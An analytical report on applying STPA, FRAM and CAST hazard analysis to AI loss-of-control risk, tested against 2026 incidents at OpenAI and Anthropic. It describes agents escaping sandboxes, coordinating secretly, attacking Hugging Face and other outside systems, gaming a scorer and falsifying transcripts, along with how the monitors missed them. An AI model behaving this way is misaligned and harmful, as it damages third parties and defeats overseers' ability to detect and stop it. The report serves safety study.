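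FRAM is meant for work that analysts have watched, but this analysis had only descriptions of how the work is supposed to go. The patterns are plausible, but nobody has shown that any of them is happening. FRAM also assumes that variation comes from people and systems doing their best in imperfect conditions, which the paper notes would not hold for an agent that was deliberately adapting its behaviour to evade monitoring. The method can therefore help explain how a company's safeguards might have weakened by the time such an agent arrived, but not how the agent would respond. The analysis also had to drop FRAM's usual assumption that technology behaves predictably, because the agent's output varies at least as much as a person's.

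They report discarding two other patterns. The first, in which information leaked as a side effect of the agent's work, seemed unrealistic given the controls they had assumed. The second, in which the infrastructure behind the controls decayed, turned out to be ordinary software quality management. Reporting discarded patterns is good practice, and few hazard analyses do it. But the reason for dropping the first is open to question, because STPA analysts keep an entry even when a safeguard exists, and these safeguards were assumptions about a generic company. A real company would have to check that it has those controls, and that they work, before dropping the leak pattern.

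### 250 scenarios from a language model

For STPA's fourth step, the authors had a large language model (LLM) propose causes in each of Thomas's four classes for each of the 22 unsafe control actions. It produced about 250 scenarios, roughly three for each pairing of action and class. These were too detailed for such a simple control structure, so a second instance of the model sorted them into general types, which the authors call archetypes. The paper's text gives about 30 archetypes, but its table lists 35.

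| Class | Archetypes | Typical problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe command despite correct feedback | 10 | Controllers trust the agent too much, or assume that stopping it is someone else's job |
| 2. Unsafe command because of bad feedback | 9 | Information is late or out of date, or measures the wrong thing |
| 3. Correct command not carried out | 7 | The command fails on the way or reaches the wrong target |
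| 4. Process does not respond as commanded | 9 | The effects of the agent's work continue after it has stopped |

Most of these could happen with a well-meaning agent. Only a few describe a system that works against its controllers, for instance by finding a way around a restriction.

The authors describe the 250 scenarios as "independently verified" but do not say who checked them or how many were rejected. Checking a list can remove bad entries but won't reveal scenarios the model never proposed. The authors acknowledge this limit, warning that an LLM can skew which scenarios people consider and calling the archetypes candidates, not a complete list.

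The results have at least one visible gap. The most alarming of the 22 entries is that the agent writes code containing vulnerabilities, backdoors or other harmful content. The table links it to a single archetype, in which a controller has become overconfident and stopped checking. Here the controller is the agent, so the archetype would mean that the agent trusts the codebase too much. No archetype covers an agent that writes harmful code because it has goals of its own, although Barrett and colleagues' catalogue, which Fillingham co-wrote, contains several causes of that kind. Another archetype, in which code that is safe by itself creates a vulnerability in combination with existing code, would fit this entry well, but the table links that archetype to the agent failing to write code at all. The paper prints only the archetypes, so readers cannot tell whether the original 250 scenarios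 covered these cases before the second model grouped them.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the following month that Fleming co-wrote, tested an STPA tool with five LLMs and found that the results depended heavily on the model. The tool creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action, and the model must either fill it or explain why it does not apply. The team analysed an automatic car brake, a medical infusion pump and a drone landing system. One model produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, while another produced 183. Repeated runs of the same model usually gave similar totals, so a team that tested one model several times might think its list was complete. No human experts scored the results, so it is unknown whether the longest lists contained more real dangers.

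*Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) reports a more encouraging figure, with several LLMs finding about 92 percent of the unsafe control actions in a set of STPA tasks. Calculating such a percentage requires a full list, which analysts can come close to producing for unsafe control actions by going through every controller, command and type of unsafe action. The possible causes of those actions have no such limit, and Carlucci and colleagues left the causes to the model.

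### What another team would have found

The authors say that other analysts using the same sources would plausibly draw a different control structure and find different hazards. Mylius's study, which also covers an agent inside an AI company, lists fourteen entities and at least 24 commands, while theirs has three controllers and seven commands. Both studies include a team that shuts the agent down too late, but Mylius attributes the delay mainly to commercial pressure.

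Carlucci and colleagues do have an archetype for people who know the safe action but would face negative consequences for taking it. They link it to an engineer who stops the agent late and to an oversight team that never stops it, but not to an oversight team that stops it late. A company investigating this delay with only their table would therefore not be directed to the cause Mylius considered most fully. Some of the difference arises because Mylius published only one scenario for each command.

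Experiments outside AI suggest that such differences are normal. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared STPA with FMEA and fault trees on safety-critical software.

| Method | Average recall | Average coverage | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 0.443 | 0.70 | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 0.326 | 0.60 | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 0.231 | 0.30 | 88 minutes |

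Recall is the share of the expected results that participants found. STPA did best on both measures, but participants using it found less than half of the expected results and took the longest.

*Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (2022) examined whether people get the same results when they repeat an analysis. STPA identified the most risks of the three methods tested, but its reliability and its agreement with a reference analysis were only weak to moderate. McCormack, Read and Hulme, in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, compared four methods, including STPA and FRAM, on a hypothetical manual handling task. STPA had the highest hit rate and the second-lowest rate of false alarms. But a different analyst used each method, so differences in skill between analysts may explain STPA's results.

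The coding agent study has a similar weakness. It presents the different findings of STECA, STPA and FRAM as evidence that the methods complement each other, and the codebase saturation pattern supports this. But nobody applied any method twice, so some of the differences may have come from the people applying the methods.

Clearer instructions might reduce the variation. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) covers software that adjusts itself while running. The researchers noticed that the control structure depends on the analyst's perspective and affects the rest of the analysis. They found that fixed steps for drawing it helped organise their thinking, and added a minimum set of unsafe control actions and causes that every analyst must consider. They expected this to make results more repeatable but did not test it with several analysts.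 A shared control structure for AI companies would at least let two teams compare their results entry by entry.

### The developer's losses

Carlucci and colleagues do not rank their findings. They argue that severity and likelihood estimates need data that only the companies have, and that numbers derived from public documents would look better founded than they are. They are right to avoid such numbers, but without a ranking, a safety team has about 50 gaps, 22 unsafe control actions and 35 archetypes, and no advice on where to begin. Counting links in the table would put the oversight team's failure to stop a harmful agent first, with eleven archetypes, but that total is a poor guide to priority because it depends on what a language model happened to propose and how another instance grouped it.

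The authors had worried that public documents would contain too little information for the methods to work, and were surprised by how far they got. They also say that all three methods produced findings that tests of the model alone would have missed. That is true but unsurprising, since nobody expects a capability test to show who can authorise a pause. An internal audit or a good security review might have found some of the same gaps, and the companies' own reports already included some of the weaknesses in monitoring.

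Another limitation is that the study counts only losses to the developer and its executives, so its list includes damage to reputation and revenue but not deaths or harm to the public. The theft of a dangerous model would count as a loss of intellectual property, though people outside the company would worry more about what the thief did with it. The authors acknowledge that this approach seems to understate the stakes, but they chose it because mixing the company's losses with society's would blur the system boundary and make the requirements too vague to use.

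That is a fair reason to analyze the company first, but the worst loss-of-control scenarios all fall under the postponed analysis of society. That analysis would need controllers above the company, beginning with the regulator, which would need feedback from the company. California's incident reports are meant to provide some of that feedback. In the paper's table, the duty to send those reports is one of the four commands without a named controller.

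## July to September 2026: comparing the analyses with real incidents

In July 2026, a few weeks after the coding agent study appeared, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computer systems. Anthropic then searched its own records and found four incidents in which its models had attacked outside systems during tests. These incidents became public after the STPA studies, so they can be used to check which failures the analysts had foreseen and which they had left out.

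### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit security flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it did not plan to release. It switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the results would show the models' full abilities. It kept the agents in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they got out. OpenAI reported on August 26 that between July 11 and July 13 the agents ran code on 41 server instances belonging to the AI model and dataset host Hugging Face and downloaded four of its private code repositories.

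For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

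The trouble had begun two months earlier, as OpenAI's chronology shows.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Agents in training runs start leaving messages for one another |
| About May 26 | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices some of this activity |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
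| July 5 | Responders find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal software service, and OpenAI takes it offline |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| July 19 | A new alert arrives at 12:03, and responders begin stopping the runs at 17:37 |
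| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved and tells Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what an agent wrote and did. It found a fourth in August. According to Anthropic, all four took place in security exercises built by the same outside partner. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The four incidents covered seven runs, each with a single copy of Claude working for 10 to 34 hours.

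Anthropic is most worried by a case in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and deleted some of the company's records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped once it identified them as real. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

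Anthropic did not know about any of this at the time. In a letter to the company, Rep. Casar's office in the US House of Representatives noted that Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and that the earliest case then known had gone unnoticed for about three months. The January case went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic later widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

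Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains part of the delay. The company had improved its monitoring of agents that employees use for coding, but the improvements did not cover evaluations, especially those that partners run. For these it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

### Matching the incidents to the published hazards

The table matches these events with entries from Mylius and from *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, the coding agent study. The matches are this report's own, not the companies' or the analysts', and another reader could reasonably match some events differently.

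| Published entry | Attack on Hugging Face | Anthropic's incidents |
|---|---|---|
| People stop the agent late or not at all (both studies) | Fits. On June 27 staff knew about the activity and let the run continue | Does not fit. Nobody knew, so nobody had a decision to delay |
| Feedback is missing or late (coding agent study) | Fits. OpenAI was not monitoring the agents' reasoning in these tests | Fits. Anthropic found the cases months later in old transcripts |
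| The agent has wider permissions than its task requires (coding agent study) | Fits in part. Agents gained administrator rights, but they could exchange messages without any extra permissions | Fits. The exercises were meant to be offline, and the agents had an internet connection |
| The agent sets up unauthorised communication channels (Mylius) | Fits. The message board was one | Does not fit well. Each agent worked alone, over a connection that people had left open |
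| The agent influences the tests used to judge it (coding agent study) | Fits. Agents took over parts of the test environment and tried to fool the scorer | Does not fit. Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight |
| The safeguards do not match the model's abilities (coding agent study) | Fits | Fits |

The last row deserves the least credit. An AI system that causes harm has either got past its safeguards or met none, so "the safeguards did not match" would fit almost any incident. Missing feedback deserves little more credit, because slow detection is common in ordinary computer break-ins and a security analyst would have expected it without STPA. The coding agent study also drew on company documents that already described agents getting around restrictions, so some of its hazards were generalisations from known cases.

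An entry deserves more credit if a plausible incident could have contradicted it. For example, Carlucci and colleagues had noted that nobody was assigned the power to pause a model. After the attack, OpenAI promised to clarify "decision rights" for incidents like this one, including who may pause or stop the activity. This does not prove that nobody held the power in June, but it suggests that the responsibility was unclear, because a company with a clear chain of command would not have needed the change.

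The June 27 decision closely matches Mylius's unsafe control action, since people knew about the activity and did not stop it. His explanation, commercial pressure, remains untested. OpenAI doesn't say why the on-call staff thought the run could continue. They may have wanted the results, or seen many similar alerts come to nothing.

Three important events have no entry in either table of unsafe control actions:

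- **Resuming too soon.** OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on July 7, two days after it had found the compromised service, and agents were back on the internet the next day. In STPA's terms this is a stop that ended too early. Mylius listed only a shutdown that lasts too long, and the coding agent study listed nothing of this type.
- **Stopping a whole model.** Both stop commands in the coding agent study apply to one copy. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work with the research model's family, but it found and shut down one more version on July 29.
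- **An agent that cannot stop itself.** The early Opus 4.6 went on to attack real systems after failing to abort. Neither study includes a command by which the agent hands the task back to people.

The method would probably have produced all three if the analysts had included these commands and checked each against the four types, so the gaps come from how they drew their control structures. This is much easier to say after the incidents than before.

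### Nine days and thirty minutes

In the coding agent study, humans review flagged activity about 30 minutes after an interaction ends. OpenAI's agents first got data out of Hugging Face's systems early on July 11, and the alert that led OpenAI to stop them came about 200 hours later, on July 19. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face until July 20, nine days after it began. It had contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but as a customer asking whether its own data were affected.

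The two figures measure different things, however. The 30 minutes came from OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents, which did not cover these evaluations. Agents set off the July 19 alert by attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, not Hugging Face. OpenAI does not report any alert triggered by the Hugging Face attack. The coding agent study had modelled a slow feedback channel, but that channel did not exist where the incident happened.

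The agents' speed was not the main problem either, since they reached the internet about 76 hours before they first got data out of Hugging Face. On July 19 the responders took five and a half hours from alert to first stop, which would have been quick enough on July 8 if anyone had noticed. The margin was smaller once the agents got inside, because they went from running code in one place to having administrator access across several of Hugging Face's computing clusters in under 13 hours.

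OpenAI says its new monitoring, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It designed the system after studying the incident, so catching that incident is an easy test. Anthropic ran new monitors of the same general kind over its own cases, and they missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led them to treat the systems it was attacking as simulated.

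### Where the analysts had drawn their limits

Mylius covered only agents in use, and Barrett and colleagues covered only operation. The coding agent study covered one agent doing a company's everyday programming. But all these incidents happened during evaluations, and the events at OpenAI began in training.

Leaving evaluations out of a hazard analysis is a mistake, because developers deliberately remove safeguards during them to measure what a model can do. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that giving a model the instructions and software of its commercial coding product could cut its tendency to attack out-of-scope systems to less than one percent of the earlier level. The models were therefore more dangerous during evaluations, which was also where OpenAI monitored their reasoning least. A control structure for evaluations would have shown both problems together.

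The coding agent study mentions this phase as background. It assumes that a generic company runs agents' actions in training and evaluation inside sandboxes without general access to its computing clusters. It also assumes structural limits on communication between copies of a model, although it quotes Anthropic's concession that "models will discover unmonitored channels". Both assumptions failed at OpenAI, which shows why STPA analysts keep an entry in the analysis even when a safeguard exists.

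Barrett and colleagues had excluded cooperation between AI agents, and Mylius considered it only between an agent and its monitor. METR describes cooperation on a much larger scale, in which one agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Others developed conventions for claiming a job or vetoing a plan, and some ran experiments that risked their own scores to gain information for the group. In STPA's terms, the agents built their own control structure, with controllers that no designer had included.

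Stopping one agent on July 11 would have left hundreds of others working, with its findings still on the board. Stopping a whole run would not have been enough either, because on July 19 agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI needed a command that halted every run and cleared what the agents had stored. Anthropic's cases don't raise this problem because each involved one copy of Claude, so a single control loop can describe each case.

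Both studies also counted only the developer's losses, so a break-in at Hugging Face would appear in them as damage to OpenAI's reputation or a legal problem. In these incidents, the harm to the companies that lost data or had records deleted mattered more.

### What the agents believed

STPA raises the question of whether better information would have prevented an unsafe action, and Anthropic's experiments help to answer it. Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. If it had simply been misled, its unsafe action would belong to class 2 in Thomas's scheme (unsafe commands caused by bad feedback), and accurate information would fix the problem.

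Researchers at Anthropic tested this by restarting the model from points in the transcript with edited evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, although the model acknowledged possible harm more often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs without the preceding context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic now calls this biased reasoning and has withdrawn its July 30 claim that the incidents were closer to operational failures. Most of the fault therefore belongs in class 1, an unsafe command despite adequate feedback.

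Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so the missing information was a large part of the cause.

The two models broke the same constraint but need different fixes. Clearer instructions would help Opus 4.7 a lot and Mythos 5 much less, which needs different training or a safeguard that does not depend on its judgement. Without the experiments, an analyst could only have guessed which model needed which fix. In a simulated version of its exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models correctly said that their environment was simulated.

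Barrett and colleagues had imagined an AI agent that altered the record of a conversation to hide a decision. OpenAI's agents attempted something similar. METR found that the agents had researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, and that about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated contained small-scale falsification. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The agents were mostly trying to deceive the automated scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to thwart human reviewers. This is less serious than the scenario critics worry about, in which a system hides from the people who could stop it, but it shows that analysts were right to treat the record as something an agent might change.

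### Investigating an accident with CAST

CAST, short for Causal Analysis based on System Theory, is STPA's companion method for accidents that have already happened. An investigation has five parts:

1. Collect the facts, including the system boundary, the hazard and the constraint that failed.
2. Draw the control structure as it existed at the time.
3. Take each controller in turn and work out why its actions seemed reasonable to it, given what it knew, what it believed and what pressures it was under.
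4. Look for weaknesses that affected the whole structure, such as poor communication between teams or gradual changes that nobody reviewed.
5. Recommend changes, and give someone the job of checking that they work.

The third part distinguishes CAST from an inquiry that stops when it finds someone's mistake. If an investigator writes that the on-call staff "should have stopped the run", the finding relies on knowledge of what happened on July 11 that the staff did not have. CAST assumes that most people were trying to do their jobs well, so an action that looks foolish afterwards usually means the investigator has not yet understood the situation.

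The table sketches how the third part might begin for OpenAI. The first two columns follow the company's account, and the questions are illustrative.

| Controller | What happened | What an investigator would still need to ask |
|---|---|---|
| The internal team that noticed the activity in late May | It saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | Whom did the team tell, and whose job was it to act? |
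| The on-call staff on June 27 | They had the link to the evaluation and advised that the run need not stop | What did they think the agents could do? How many similar alerts had been harmless? |
| The leaders responsible for incident response on July 5 and 6 | They were not aware of how significant the agents' messages were | Why did the findings from May and June not reach them? |

The on-call staff had the relevant feedback but made the wrong decision, while the leaders lacked feedback that other people in the company had. Better monitoring tools would not have helped either group much, because the monitoring tool worked on June 27.

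Neither published investigation covers these questions in depth. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's response, and OpenAI says it is separately reviewing its handling of early signals. METR has since called for independent investigations of such incidents. According to the AI news site The Decoder, investigators under this proposal would establish which safeguards were active, how an agent's reasoning developed and whether it deceived people, and then trace the behaviour to its causes in training. They would also assess whether the developer's planned changes would work. A CAST investigation would examine the reasoning of the people involved as closely as the agent's.

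Anthropic's incidents may get a closer look. The company has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks, and its employees may share confidential information. An investigator using CAST would also include the outside partner in the control structure, since the partner built the exercises and Anthropic relied on them being sealed. Anthropic admits that it had no adequate process for verifying that they were.

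### What the companies changed

OpenAI's report and Anthropic's August post don't mention STPA or CAST, but many of the changes they describe repair the kinds of control loops that these methods examine.

| Weak point | Change at OpenAI | Change at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices | Monitoring of agents' reasoning now extends to training and evaluation, with a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes | An automatic classifier watches for escape attempts in real time |
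| People notice but do not stop the agent | Staff must pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | The classifier blocks the action and ends the task before alerting a person |
| The stop command reaches too few agents | OpenAI is building a tool to halt evaluations across the company by model, agent or type of test | Not described |
| The agent lacks clear limits | OpenAI is adding training against unauthorised actions | Instructions must state which systems are in scope and forbid internet access outright |

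The last entry for Anthropic is a small change in the agent's instructions, from "You do not have internet access" to "You should not access the internet." The new wording is a command, so it still applies if the agent finds an open connection and learns that the old statement was false. In STPA's terms, the earlier instructions described the safeguard but did not state the constraint. Anthropic also asks partners to check that each exercise has a solution, since agents with impossible tasks tend to look for one elsewhere.

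OpenAI's 30-minute rule changes the decision that went wrong on June 27 by requiring staff to have a reason to let an evaluation continue, rather than to stop it. This is a better rule for a night shift with incomplete information, but it can also be applied unsafely. Frequent false alarms would put pressure on staff to clear alerts quickly, and the rule gives little protection if they accept weak reasons to continue. This has already happened in training at Anthropic, where human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false positives, and the tasks stayed in use too long.
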